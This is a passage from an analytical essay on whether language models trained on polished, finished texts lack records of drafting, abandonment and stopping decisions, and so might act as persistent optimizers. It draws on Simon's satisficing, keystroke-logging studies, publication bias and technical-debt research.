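# Finished texts and missing drafts: does imitating polished records make behaviour look like persistent optimization?

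## What does a finished text leave out, and why might that matter for a system that imitates it?

Language models learn to write by predicting text that people wrote. Most of that text is finished work, such as books, articles, published code and posts. Finished work leaves out most of how the author got there, including the failures and the point at which the author stopped. If the text doesn't show people giving up or settling for less, a system that imitates it might keep going where people would have stopped, though whether it does is an open question.

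Suppose an author has an essay due on Friday. She starts three. She drops the first after a page because the argument falls apart, and the second after two days because it bores her. She redrafts the third four times and submits it at the deadline, although she still dislikes the ending. The reader sees only the submitted essay, which shows none of this history.

The reader has a finished record, meaning a text as its author released it, without the earlier versions and attempts. The reader lacks a process trace, which is any record of how a piece of work came about, such as drafts, deletions, notes, pauses or a diary entry about giving up. Here the trace would have included the four earlier versions of the submitted essay, the two abandoned essays and the stopping decision, the point at which a person ends work on something because it is good enough, because time has run out or because they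 give up. This author stopped because of the deadline, but the reader cannot tell this from the essay. An author who was delighted with the essay on Tuesday and stopped work then could have submitted the same words.

These losses mislead in different directions. Selection on quality removes the worse drafts, so a reader who knows the author only by her submitted essay will underestimate how much she reworked it. Selection on completion removes the abandoned projects, so the same reader will overestimate how often she finishes what she starts. The reader sees one essay finished out of one, when she actually finished one out of three.

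### How people stop

The standard account of how people end a search comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists of the time described a maximizer, someone who knows the options, can rank every outcome and picks the highest-scoring option. Simon objected that nobody had evidence of people doing such computations in choices of any complexity.

Simon replaced it with a simpler procedure. The chooser looks at options one after another and takes the first with a satisfactory outcome, meaning one that reaches the chooser's aspiration level, the minimum they will accept. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, although the rise to $25,000 would leave him better off. One of Simon's reasons for treating them alike is that offers may come one at a time, so the seller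 has to accept or refuse each before he hears the next. Chess players do something similar when they find a forced mate and play it without checking whether another move also mates. Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight a side, allows about 10^24 legal continuations, but he needed to consider fewer than 100 because he was looking for a good move instead of the best one.

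The word for this, satisficing, came a year later in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), where Simon asked how simple an organism's way of choosing could be if it has several needs and little information. In a later comment on that work, reproduced in Collins's *Simon's Models of My Life*, he compared satisficing to natural selection, in which survivors only have to be fitter than the competitors who lose.

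Let v(x) be the value of an option x and R the aspiration level. A satisficer examines x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and stops at the first one for which v(x) ≥ R. A maximizer compares all the options and takes the one with the largest v(x). Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, point out that optimizing is a special case of satisficing, because if R lies between the values of the best and second-best options, only the best meets it. But a searcher seldom knows even roughly what the best option is worth, which is necessary to set R there deliberately.

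Much therefore depends on where the level sits and how it moves. In Simon's account, it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. The fall ensures that a search ends, because failure lowers the level until some option meets it. Suppose the essay's writer began the week wanting a nine out of ten, and her five versions were worth four, five, six, six and seven. By Thursday night she would have accepted an eight, and by Friday noon she would accept a seven. The reader gets the version worth seven, and nothing in the text shows that she ever wanted a nine.

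Simon also described choosers who respond to failure by keeping their standard and searching for options they had not considered before. The more persistent the organism, he wrote, the more it adjusts the set of options and the less it adjusts its aspiration level. Persistent optimization means continuing to improve a result or pursue a goal past the point where a person would have settled or given up. In Simon's terms, a persistent optimizer has an aspiration level that hardly falls and a set of options that keeps growing. He would not say that more persistence is more rational, or less. Judging that requires knowing the time and resources further search would take, and his main point was that choosers generally do not know this.

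In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon works out what a seller with good information about future offers should do. Each day, the seller's best acceptance price equals the sale price he can expect if he refuses today and acts optimally from tomorrow on. An ordinary seller lacks this information, so he starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, until he accepts one. Both sellers have an acceptance price and both stop, so the end of a search doesn't prove that the searcher settled for something good enough. In 1961 the economist George Stigler built a similar idea into the theory of search, with a rule that one should stop looking for information when more of it costs more than it is worth. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, summarizes Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that following this rule may take more time, knowledge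 and computation than the problem it was meant to simplify.

Simon said that common experience was his basis for claiming that people satisfice. Wall cites a 2011 laboratory study by Caplin and colleagues that gave considerable support to two elements of satisficing, looking at options in sequence and stopping at a satisfactory one. In his Nobel lecture, Simon remarked that the economists who insist most firmly on maximizing become satisficers when they judge their own theories.

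Satisficers can search hard before they settle. Wall simulated organizations whose managers satisfice by Simon's rules, and compared them with managers who use hill-climbing, a procedure that changes one or a few features of the current solution and keeps the change only if it improves the result. Hill-climbing has no standard of good enough and continues until no nearby change helps, so it often gets stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Yet when Wall made the parts of the problem depend more on one another, it was the satisficing managers whose aspiration levels fluctuated, sometimes falling below zero, and who searched intensely enough to threaten the organization's stability.

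### How a model learns from text

Language models are usually first trained to predict the next word. Steve Newman's 2023 essay *Process vs. Product* illustrates this with the words "The capital of France is". The untrained network has random connection strengths and might answer "toaster". Training adjusts the strengths to make "Paris" more likely and other words less likely, and repeats this trillions of times with different passages. To produce text, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

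At every step of training, the target is whatever the author wrote next. Nobody grades the passage for truth or quality. Newman observes that the procedure gives each word equal weight, so "The capital city of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" count as about equally far from "The capital of France is Paris", because each differs by one word. This kind of training is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour, in this case text. A base model is a language model that has had only this training.

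Companies rarely release a base model as their product. They first put it through post-training, which uses chosen examples or reward to turn it into an assistant or an agent. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. The system makes attempts, something scores the outcomes, and the training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The Algorithmic Bridge adds a further phase, inference, when the trained model uses computing power on the question it is given, in a comparison of OpenAI's o1 model with the earlier GPT series.

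Newman uses AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, to contrast imitation with reward. DeepMind first trained a network to imitate human experts, using 30 million of their moves, until it predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time; the previous record was 44 per cent. But DeepMind wanted a program that would beat the best players, so it had AlphaGo play thousands of games between its own networks and reinforced the moves that led to wins. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. A system that learns from a score can become persistent if persistence raises the score, whatever its human examples were like. Any account of how finished texts affect a model therefore has to separate their effects from those of rewards.

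### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case for expecting trouble runs as follows.

1. People mostly settle. They accept a result that meets an aspiration level, often one that has come down along the way, and they drop many projects altogether.
2. Finished records do not show the settling. They contain the accepted result, without the lowered standard, the abandoned attempts or the stopping decision.
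3. Imitation copies what the record contains.
4. So the behaviour of a system that imitates finished records will look more persistent than that of the people who wrote them.

One reason to expect moderate behaviour from AI systems is that they learn from people. People get tired, lose interest and settle for a second-best option because it is convenient, and few give up everything else in their lives for one project. A system that copies them ought to pick up some of that moderation. But if writers are often moderate and their finished texts rarely show it, copying those texts is a poor way to learn moderation. Newman makes the related claim that a tool which relies on imitating people will stay at human levels of skill. Even if so, a limit on skill doesn't ensure moderation, because a system could be no better than a competent clerk at any single step and still fail to stop when it should.

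The premises are not equally strong. Simon's account and later experiments give good evidence that people settle for good enough, though a well-informed maximizer would sometimes stop at the same point. Studies that log what writers delete partly measure how much of this settling is missing from finished texts. Some of it remains, because people sometimes write about quitting.

Premise 3 causes more difficulty. The essay that got a seven is in the record as a seven. A base model that learns from many such essays learns to write sevens, because training rewards it for matching what the author released, not what she had hoped for on Monday. In that sense, her settling survived as a level of quality, but the record leaves out the moment when she looked at the draft and decided to release it.

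A lack of examples of stopping does not imply that a model will carry on. Training text that never shows anyone abandoning an essay mostly doesn't show anyone rewriting one four times either, so one could as easily predict that the model will write a single version and stop. To conclude that it will persist, we need a further fact about what models do in situations their training text does not cover.

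The conclusion is also ambiguous, and much of the argument's appeal comes from shifting between its two meanings. One is that finished work looks optimized, because the reader sees the polish and none of the false starts. The other is that a model trained on finished work acts as an optimizer, in that it keeps improving, retrying or pursuing a goal after a person would have stopped. The first can be true when the second is false. A base model that writes a tidy essay in one pass has produced something that looks like the result of long work, but it has compared no alternatives and revised nothing. Conversely, an agent making its fortieth attempt to fix a broken piece of code is clearly persistent, however ugly the code is.

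Evidence that published prose is more polished than its drafts is weak evidence that a model imitating that prose has become a persistent optimizer. To show that it has, researchers must watch the model work, give it the chance to stop, and compare what it does with what people do on the same task.

### Newman's opposite conclusion

Newman's essay is an early and clear statement of the premise that finished records leave out the work that produced them. "We don't show them writing and editing, we just show them books," he writes of language models. Their training data includes Arthur Conan Doyle's stories but not how he devised the plots, and working code but not the debugging. Newman compares this with teaching a child long multiplication by showing her a list of correct products, whereas schools teach the procedure. He reports that GPT-4 got 3523 × 5573 wrong in all ten attempts.

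From this he concluded that models would be bad at sustained work, which is nearly the opposite of the worry about persistence. He reasoned that a person writing a textbook does much besides adding the next word. She notices that a concept in chapter four depends on one she had planned for chapter six, so she stops mid-paragraph to change the outline. The finished textbook doesn't show that she did this, so a model trained on textbooks has little chance to learn it. He thought models would need separate training data for the "exploratory, iterative processes" of hard tasks, gathered by watching people work or by letting a system attempt the task many times.

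Newman did find one early case of the former. Google had trained a coding tool on the sequence of its programmers' edits. When its researchers started the tool on a blank file, it wrote a working skeleton of the program first and then added features. But the tool had access only to the edits. Newman notes that if a programmer stopped to think for five minutes, none of that thinking reached the training data.

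Newman had in mind the drafts that finished texts leave out, which show how people improve their work. The worry about persistence is that finished texts also leave out abandoned attempts and decisions to stop, so a system that imitates them sees little of how people end their work. The two predictions are compatible, since a system could be clumsy at revising and also unable to judge when to stop.

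Newman's pessimism about language models has not held up well. He was "fairly skeptical" that they would come to talk themselves step by step through a complex problem, but OpenAI's o1 and its successors do that. He also said that this ability would still require training on the process, and the later systems support that claim. In his follow-up on o1 and AlphaProof, Google's system for mathematical proofs, Newman stresses that both rely on training data that contains the path to a solution as well as the solution. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AlphaProof as an agent that learns to find proofs through reinforcement learning. If models learned to do long, self-correcting work in this way, a reasoning model's persistence on a problem may come from its rewards and worked solutions, and its behaviour alone cannot show what the finished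 texts contributed.

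## How much drafting and abandoned work is lost from written records?

To understand how finished texts affect a model, we first need some idea of how much they leave out. Part of that can be counted. Some researchers have recorded people's keystrokes and compared what they typed with what stayed in the text. Others have followed whole groups of studies to see which became papers.

### Words that writers delete

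Researchers usually record writing with keystroke logging. A program runs in the background and stores every key press and mouse movement, and when it happened. Researchers can replay the session or calculate how much the writer typed and deleted and how long she paused. Public revision histories preserve some saved versions of a text, but logging also records what a writer deletes before saving.

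In one logged session, a Swedish university student spent 29 minutes writing an essay about cheating in schools. After her first sentence she paused for nine seconds, then began the second with the Swedish for "Cheating has probably occurred". She pressed backspace 26 times, waited another eleven seconds and wrote "As a rule" instead. Her finished essay had 2,289 characters and took 3,504 key presses and mouse movements. The difference of 1,215 overstates how much she deleted, because typing and erasing a letter took two key presses, and she may also have moved around in the text. If she erased everything with the backspace key, she deleted at most about 600 characters, roughly a fifth of what she typed.

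In *SCHOLAWRITE*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) logged ten computer science graduate students over four months as they wrote conference papers. A browser extension recorded their work in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific documents. The dataset holds 61,504 edits from five projects, all of which ended as preprints, papers that authors post online themselves. Le and colleagues also used the dataset to fine-tune language models. The last column and bottom row of this table are calculated from the published counts.

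| Project | Authors logged | Words added | Words deleted | Deleted as share of added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 3 | 17,387 | 11,739 | 68% |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 23,835 | 15,158 | 64% |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 7,779 | 2,308 | 30% |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 12,448 | 7,621 | 61% |
| 5 | 9 of 18 | 57,511 | 25,853 | 45% |
| All | | 118,960 | 62,679 | 53% |

The authors deleted 53 words for every 100 they added, but this ratio only approximates the share of their writing that readers never see. If a writer deletes a sentence and retypes it with one word changed, the unchanged words may count as both deleted and added, which makes the loss look larger than it was. The log also omits a lot of the writing. In four of the projects it covers only one of three or four authors, and the extension did not record outlines on paper or drafts in other programs. Ten students at one American university are also too few to show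 what writers in general do.

Some deletions only correct typing errors, but a word count doesn't separate these from false starts and revisions. In *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing*, Deane, Roth and colleagues (2018) had 463 eighth-graders copy an article, draft an essay and, in a later session, edit the essay. When the students copied, they made only local corrections. When they drafted, they backspaced a good deal, which Deane and colleagues attribute to false starts and to revising sentences as they wrote.

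The labels in ScholaWrite don't fully separate false starts from other drafting. Le and colleagues labelled each edit by what the writer was trying to do, but they treated all the back-and-forth before a sentence was complete as "text production" and kept the revision labels for later changes. Text production accounts for 57 per cent of the edits and the revision labels for about 25 per cent, so counting only the revision labels would miss many of the false starts.

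The share of deleted words seems to depend heavily on how long people work on a text. Koo, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the End-to-end Writing Trajectory in Scholarly Manuscripts*, logged four people as each spent thirty minutes describing their research plans. The four added 3,651 words and deleted 452, or 12 per cent. One deleted 348 words out of 1,304, and another 13 out of 886. The gap between 12 and 53 per cent suggests that writers discard much of their text when they return to it later, although the people and the tasks also differed.

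Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025), in *The KLiCKe Corpus*, give some reason to doubt that better texts involve more deletion. They hired American adults online to write timed argumentative essays, logged the keystrokes and had trained raters score the essays from one to six. The corpus contains 4,992 essays, which took an average of 3,365 keystrokes each. In a sample of 400, the higher-scoring writers deleted a slightly smaller share of what they typed and inserted a larger share. Deletion was the weakest of eight predictors of the score, far behind typing speed and vocabulary.

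People can also work hard on a text without changing its measured quality much. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 869 sessions in which people revised abstracts of computer science papers, some original and some generated by an AI system. The editors made 236,033 edits and had an incentive to do well, since reviewers would accept or reject the result. Of five measures of writing quality, only two changed significantly, both in the AI-written abstracts, and one of those got worse. The number of edits is therefore evidence of effort but a poor guide to how much the text improved.

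### What the keystrokes miss

The participant who deleted only 13 words typed a coherent text from start to finish without going back. Two annotators labelled the session for Koo and colleagues, and almost completely disagreed about whether the participant was planning or writing. Koo and colleagues assume that any planning happened in the writer's head or in another document. They suggest that participants in future studies talk while they write.

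Psychologists were recording people as they wrote by 1980, when Hayes and Flower described a typical session in *Writing as Problem Solving*. The subject sits in a quiet office with pencil, paper and a running tape recorder, opens an envelope containing a topic and an intended audience, and thinks aloud for about an hour while writing. The researchers then study the transcript together with the essay and all the notes.

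One subject had to write about the arguments for and against abortion for a hostile audience. Early on she planned to argue that women are entitled to keep their families small, but midway through the session she dropped this argument because her audience did not share that view. Another writer considered a joke and decided it wouldn't work. He also planned to cover three separate themes, until he noticed how they were related and put them under one heading. A keystroke log would show such changes only if the writer had to alter text already typed.

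Hayes and Flower concluded that a writer who finds a goal hard to meet may modify or abandon it. This resembles how Simon's choosers lower their aspiration level after failures. But Hayes and Flower's model of writing did not yet include a mechanism for modifying or abandoning goals, because they lacked the data to specify one.

Tian and colleagues warn that thinking aloud may disrupt the thinking that researchers want to observe, and that it is harder to use on a large scale than keystroke logging. The tapes show that writers drop plans as they work, but provide no rate to compare with the 53 per cent for words.

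### When the writer stops

Hayes and Flower's typical session ends when the subject says something like "Well, that's it". This shows that she stopped, but not whether she was pleased with the essay, tired of it or out of time. A keystroke log contains even less information, because it ends with the last change to the text, which might be a trivial correction.

Le and colleagues used fifteen labels for what the authors they studied were trying to do. Three cover planning, five cover turning the plan into text, and seven cover revision, including the formatting of citations. None covers deciding to stop, and such a label would be hard to add because each label belongs to an edit and a decision to leave the text alone produces none. Le and colleagues also discarded actions that revealed no intention, such as switching between files. If an author read the whole paper one last time and changed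 nothing, the dataset would probably contain no sign of it.

In the last third of the projects, the authors had 227 spells of producing text, compared with 221 in the first third, and their spells of work on clarity rose from 43 to 99. If they had stopped because they could find nothing left to add or improve, the work would probably have tapered off. They were writing for conferences, so deadlines may have ended the work instead, but we can't tell from these counts.

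In KLiCKe, the experimenters largely decided when people could finish. The submit button did not work until 30 minutes had passed, and the page warned anyone who was inactive for more than two minutes. Writers averaged 26.4 minutes between their first keystroke and last change. The rest of the session could include planning at the start and, at the end, proofreading or waiting for the button. The log could end with the same inactive period whether a writer was satisfied after twenty minutes or stuck. Tian and colleagues removed these inactive periods from their analysis of 400 essays because they would have distorted the pause figures.

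Both datasets also leave out people who gave up, so they record only the drafting behind finished texts. All five ScholaWrite projects became preprints. About 10,000 people attempted the KLiCKe tasks, but Tian and colleagues removed incomplete entries, along with plagiarized and otherwise unusable ones.

### Studies that never become papers

To count abandoned projects, researchers need a list of everything that people started. Nobody has such a list for novels or essays, but *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) uses one for survey experiments. The list comes from Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, an American programme that runs experiments proposed by researchers on representative samples of adults. The programme selects the best proposals by peer review and requires samples large enough to detect an effect, so a study that found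 nothing was unlikely to be merely careless or too small.

Franco and colleagues searched for papers from the studies that the programme ran between 2002 and 2012, and emailed the researchers when they found none. They were able to establish both what 221 of the studies found and what became of them. They called a result strong if it supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses and null if it supported few or none, based on the researchers' own descriptions.

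| Result | Never written up | Written but not published | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |
| All | 45 | 70 | 106 | 221 |

The researchers never wrote up 45 of the studies, or 20 per cent. They did not write up 65 per cent of the studies with null results, compared with 4 per cent of those with strong results. Once they had written a paper, its result made no significant difference to whether it was published, so the bias against null results arose mainly from what researchers chose to write up.

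Unusually, some evidence also exists about why researchers stopped. Franco and colleagues classified detailed emails from 26 researchers who had obtained null results and written no paper. Fifteen believed that nobody would publish a null result, even when they themselves found it interesting. Nine gave the paper a lower priority and moved on to other projects. One researcher wrote that there was no paper but added, "There still may be in future," so even the person who gives up on a project may have no definite date for when they did.

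The remaining two kept pursuing their ideas after the original experiment failed, and eventually published papers that supported their hypotheses with smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. A reader of those papers has no reason to suspect that an earlier study failed. In these two cases the published record leaves out persistence, whereas in the other 24 it leaves out people giving up or putting a project aside.

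The 20 per cent figure probably underestimates how much research people abandon. It leaves out ideas that researchers dropped before applying and proposals that the programme rejected. The programme has rejected more than three-quarters of proposals since 2010. Franco and colleagues add that researchers who had put in the work to win a grant had more reason than most to publish. On the other hand, they used the programme's archive as it stood in January 2014, and some of the later studies may have been published since.

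A comparison from psychology suggests a larger loss, but its cause is less clear. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 randomly chosen psychology papers with 71 registered reports. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results, so a disappointing result doesn't prevent publication. Of the standard papers, 96 per cent reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of the registered reports.

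Suppose that ordinary studies succeed as often as registered ones, 44% of the time, and that their published success rates differ only because some failed studies were never published. The 96 successes in every 100 standard papers would then come from about 218 studies (96 divided by 0.44), of which 118 would be missing. This estimate is too simple, because researchers can also turn a failure into a success. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* lists two such practices alongside unpublished studies. In p-hacking, researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In HARKing, they look at the results first, then present a hypothesis that fits them as if they had held it all along. Researchers may also choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports.

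A p-hacked study gets published, but readers don't see the analyses that failed, so the loss is closer to a writer's deleted drafts than to an abandoned project. The gap between 96 and 44 per cent combines both kinds of loss, so we can't tell from it how many projects people gave up.

### Papers that misdescribe the thinking

HARKing goes further than leaving something out: it gives the reader a false account of how the work proceeded. The biologist Peter Medawar had made a broader accusation of this kind in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964). He complained that papers give "a totally misleading narrative" of the thinking behind a discovery, not that they get the facts wrong.

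Medawar criticized the standard order of a biology paper, in which the results come before any discussion of what they mean. Scientists who follow it have to pretend that they gathered facts with no preconceptions and only afterwards asked whether the facts pointed to a general truth. Medawar traced this to the theory that science works by induction, building general laws out of unprejudiced observations. He thought the theory was mistaken because what we observe depends on what we have seen before, and because no set of particular facts can guarantee a general statement that contains more information than they do. Mill, the theory's main advocate, had also treated discovering an idea and proving it as a single operation, although in science they are separate.

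Medawar argued that, in practice, a scientist begins with a guess. The guess determines which experiments are worth doing and which observations are relevant. If its predictions fail, the scientist must discard or modify it. Medawar wanted papers to put the discussion first and scientists to admit where their hypotheses came from. In *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, Howitt and Wilson (2014) summarize his concern that the format offers a "sanitized version" of how scientists reach conclusions and leaves them no room to discuss their thinking.

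Medawar conceded that he was exaggerating somewhat, and he had no figures. He called his view a hypothesis and left later speakers in the series to supply the facts. His remedy would not have prevented HARKing, since a paper can open with a hypothesis that its author thought of last. But if he was broadly right, a system that learns from papers is missing more than drafts. The papers describe researchers who observe, report and conclude without discarding any wrong guesses, which makes research look less like a persistent search than it was.

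### Which loss is largest?

The two losses that researchers have counted are similar in size, though words and experiments are hardly comparable units. In Le and colleagues' study, authors deleted about 1.1 words for each word they kept. Franco and colleagues found about 1.1 unpublished experiments for each published one, or 0.4 if we count only those that nobody wrote up. We can't infer much about novels or blog posts from either ratio, because novelists and bloggers work under different pressures.

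Stopping decisions are the least measured of the three. Most finished texts include no reason for stopping, so nearly all of these reasons may be lost, but neither of the large writing datasets recorded them. The best evidence is the 26 emails to Franco and colleagues from researchers who had left a study unwritten. There is no comparable set of answers from people who finished something and decided it was good enough.

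## Which records keep failed attempts and decisions to stop?

People sometimes write down that they have settled for less or given up, and much of that writing is public. Programmers mark their code as a stopgap. Someone on a help forum lists everything he has tried, and the thread ends without an answer. Novelists write to friends that they are dropping a book. If enough of this writing is in language models' training data, the premise that settling goes unrecorded is much too strong.

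### Shortcuts that programmers admit

The best evidence comes from comments, the notes programmers leave in their code for human readers. Yoshimoto, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?*, quote one from Dubbo, a framework for building software out of small services: "TODO, only check the status of one registry and no protocol now." The programmer recorded what the code did and implied what it ought to do, whereas the imagined essay that was worth a seven gave no sign that its writer had wanted a nine. A later version of the code does check every registry. In Hibernate, which connects Java programs to databases, another programmer attributed a "wierd implementation" to the "hacky behavior" of a different part of the program.

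Software engineers call the extra work that such shortcuts cause later technical debt. When programmers acknowledge the shortcut in writing, researchers call it self-admitted technical debt, following a 2014 study by Potdar and Shihab. The two read more than 101,000 code comments by hand, looking for wording that signalled an admission, according to *Investigating the Use of a Contextualized Vocabulary* (Farias, Santos and colleagues, 2016). They found admissions in between 2.4 and 31 per cent of the files in four large open-source projects. Experienced programmers introduced more of them than beginners did, and the amount did not correlate with time pressure or with how complex the code was.

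Searching for words such as "TODO" and "FIXME" misses admissions phrased in other ways, so later researchers trained classifiers on comments that people had labelled. Sridharan, Robredo and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used a dataset of 23 million comments from over 9,000 Java projects. Its makers had labelled more than 250,000 of them, just over 1 per cent, as admissions. Yoshimoto and colleagues looked only at comments inside methods, the blocks of code that do a program's work, in recent releases of eight Java projects. They found 799 admissions among 23,839 comments, or 3.4 per cent. The share in individual projects ranged from 1.1 to 8.0 per cent. Hibernate supplied 530 of the 799 admissions, and without it the overall share falls to 2.2 per cent.

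These shares are far lower than Potdar and Shihab's upper figure mainly because they are shares of comments rather than files. A file may hold dozens of comments, and one admission is enough for the file to count. The classifiers also make mistakes. Yoshimoto and colleagues read all 129 comments that their tool had flagged in three projects outside its training data, and 10 were false alarms. Because they read only flagged comments, they could not tell how many admissions the tool had missed.

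Sridharan and colleagues found that the admissions cluster around definitions, conditional branches and error handling, where programmers face uncertainty and trade-offs. The researchers interpret the admissions as evidence that programmers change code knowingly rather than simply neglecting it, which supports treating the comments as records of a choice. But someone who is content with their code has no reason to write "TODO" above it, so the comments over-represent people who stopped while dissatisfied.

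A "TODO" also differs from settling as Simon described it, because the programmer in Dubbo put off meeting the standard instead of lowering it. The postponement amounted to settling only if nobody came back to finish the work.

### How often anyone comes back

Potdar and Shihab found that programmers removed between 26 and 63 per cent of the admissions, leaving 37 to 74 per cent in place, according to *Beyond the Code* (2020). A 2017 study by Maldonado and colleagues found a higher removal rate, averaging 74.4 per cent across five projects, according to *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021). The average time before removal ranged from 82 to 613 days. The person who had introduced the shortcut usually removed it, while fixing a bug or adding a feature.

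But a programmer can remove the comment without fixing the problem. Sridharan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zampetti and colleagues in which 20 to 50 per cent of the admissions disappeared by accident, when someone deleted the whole class or method that contained them. *Wait For It* (2019) reports a higher proportion, finding that the programmer had not dealt with the problem in 58 per cent of the removals in its sample.

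If these shares apply to Maldonado's average, about 74 of every 100 admitted shortcuts would eventually disappear, but programmers would have repaired only 31 to 60 of the 100. The other 40 to 69 would have stayed until someone deleted the surrounding code, or would still be there. This is only a rough estimate because the studies used different samples, but it suggests that in a large share of cases the postponement became permanent and the programmer settled for the shortcut.

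This is also the closest thing here to a measured rate of abandonment in a public collection, though people abandoned an improvement rather than a whole project. Figures for larger pieces of work are harder to interpret. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a programmer who wants a project to adopt a change opens a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge or refuse. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, gathered about 300 million pull requests, of which 215 million were closed. But maintainers close a pull request whether they merge or refuse it, and an open one may be active or forgotten, so neither number measures how many people gave up.

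### Histories, threads and letters

The current version of a program no longer shows most of the shortcuts that its programmers once admitted. Yoshimoto and colleagues identified 5,175 removals of such admissions in the histories of the same eight projects, more than six times the 799 admissions in the releases they examined. The ratio is approximate because the 799 come from only selected parts of each project.

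Programmers can recover the earlier versions because they save their work in commits, sets of changes with a date and a short message. A commit history shows the shortcut, the comment and the repair in order. It is less informative about reasons. In Zampetti's study, programmers mentioned only 8 per cent of the removals in their commit messages.

The reasons more often appear in issues, the public threads in which users and programmers discuss bugs and proposals. *Beyond the Code* documents that programmers admit technical debt there too. Someone eventually closes most threads, and the site records who made that decision to stop and when. One has to read the discussion to learn whether the person had solved the problem or lost patience.

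Wikipedia also keeps every version of an article that an editor has saved, and a page where editors argue about it. But because nobody declares an article finished, each editor's decision to stop shows only as a lack of further edits. Similarly, readers can see that a fan fiction story has had no new chapter for five years, but unless the author left a note, they don't know whether she is stuck, bored or ill.

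Letters and diaries can preserve the failed attempts and decisions to stop that these records lack. In 1875 Flaubert put aside *Bouvard and Pécuchet* and told George Sand about it in a letter. He took the novel up again two years later and died in 1880 with it unfinished. Readers of his published correspondence can follow him as he works on the book, gives it up and returns to it, which a polished novel would not show.

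Scientists record some of their compromises in the paper itself, in the limitations or methods section. Yoshimoto and colleagues explain that they studied only eight projects because they had to build each program and run its tests, and they call the small number "a deliberate trade-off". They are describing something close to Simon's satisficing. Such passages usually cover the limits of the published study, though, and rarely mention other studies the researchers dropped.

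### What reaches the models

This writing counts against the premise only if models train on it. AI companies seldom publish details of their training data, but the makers of some open collections do. Lozhkov and colleagues describe The Stack v2, a collection built mainly from public code. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources used in the first and longest stage of training a family of open models.

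| Record | The Stack v2 | The Common Pile | Olmo 3, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Latest revision of each project's main branch | Openly licensed part of The Stack v2 | Code from GitHub |
| Earlier commits | Only within pull requests | Not a listed source | Not a listed source |
| Issues | Yes, after filtering | Yes, after filtering | Not a listed source |
| Pull requests | Only if approved or merged | Discussion threads | Not a listed source |
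| Wikipedia | Text of articles on one date | Text of articles | Text of articles |
| Help forums | Stack Overflow questions with at least three answers | Stack Exchange questions with all answers and comments; chat logs | No separate source |

None of the three lists full edit histories as a source. The clearest case is The Stack v2, which draws on Software Heritage, an archive that preserves the development history of public code, but takes only the most recent revision of each project. A shortcut that a programmer admitted in 2015 and repaired in 2018 is therefore missing, but one that nobody ever repaired is present along with its comment. This is the reverse of what one would expect from a process that favours finished work, since the record of the repair is lost while the decision to settle for a shortcut is kept.

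Admissions may be rare, but the collections are so large that models can still be trained on many of them. The pool of text from which the Olmo team drew contains 167 million code files. If 2.4 per cent of them contain an admission, the lowest rate Potdar and Shihab found for any project, that makes about 4 million files. The true number could be much lower, since many public files are small exercises, unlike the big projects in their study. People who build training sets also tend to filter code for quality. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, kept only files that a classifier rated as educational and well documented. Nobody seems to have checked whether such classifiers discard code that its author calls a hack.

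Other filters remove failure more plainly. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped pull requests that maintainers had neither approved nor merged, a rule that selects for completed work. They also dropped Stack Overflow questions with fewer than three answers, including every question that nobody answered. They stripped the comments from the source files of scientific papers, although some of the students whom Le and colleagues logged had written their plans in such hidden lines. Some records of this kind may remain, because they discarded nearly all plain-text files but kept a few types, including files named "notes" and "todo".

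The Common Pile preserves more. Kandpal and colleagues collected about 177 million issue and pull-request threads from GitHub, then removed those from projects without a suitable licence. They describe no rule for excluding failed requests. They also included public-domain proposals for changes to the Python programming language, some of which were never adopted, and logs since 2004 of Ubuntu's public chat channels, where users of that operating system ask for help and don't always get it. For Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they kept all the answers but ordered them as the sites do, with the accepted answer first and the rest by number of votes, so failed suggestions come after the solution in the text a model is trained on.

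*Olmo 3* does not list issues or forums separately, but web pages make up 76 per cent of the training mix and must include some of both. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 per cent.

The premise is therefore too broad. Training data includes people saying that they have settled or failed, probably millions of times. It much less often includes their attempts in order, how they lowered their standard, and when they stopped. A "TODO" comment shows that programmers release imperfect code, but not how long this programmer had tried to do better.

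### Tidied histories and later accounts

Defenders of the premise can reply that even these records are edited. Git, the most widely used system for storing commits, lets programmers change the commit history. A programmer who needed six commits to get something working can merge them into one, which removes the five failed attempts from that history.

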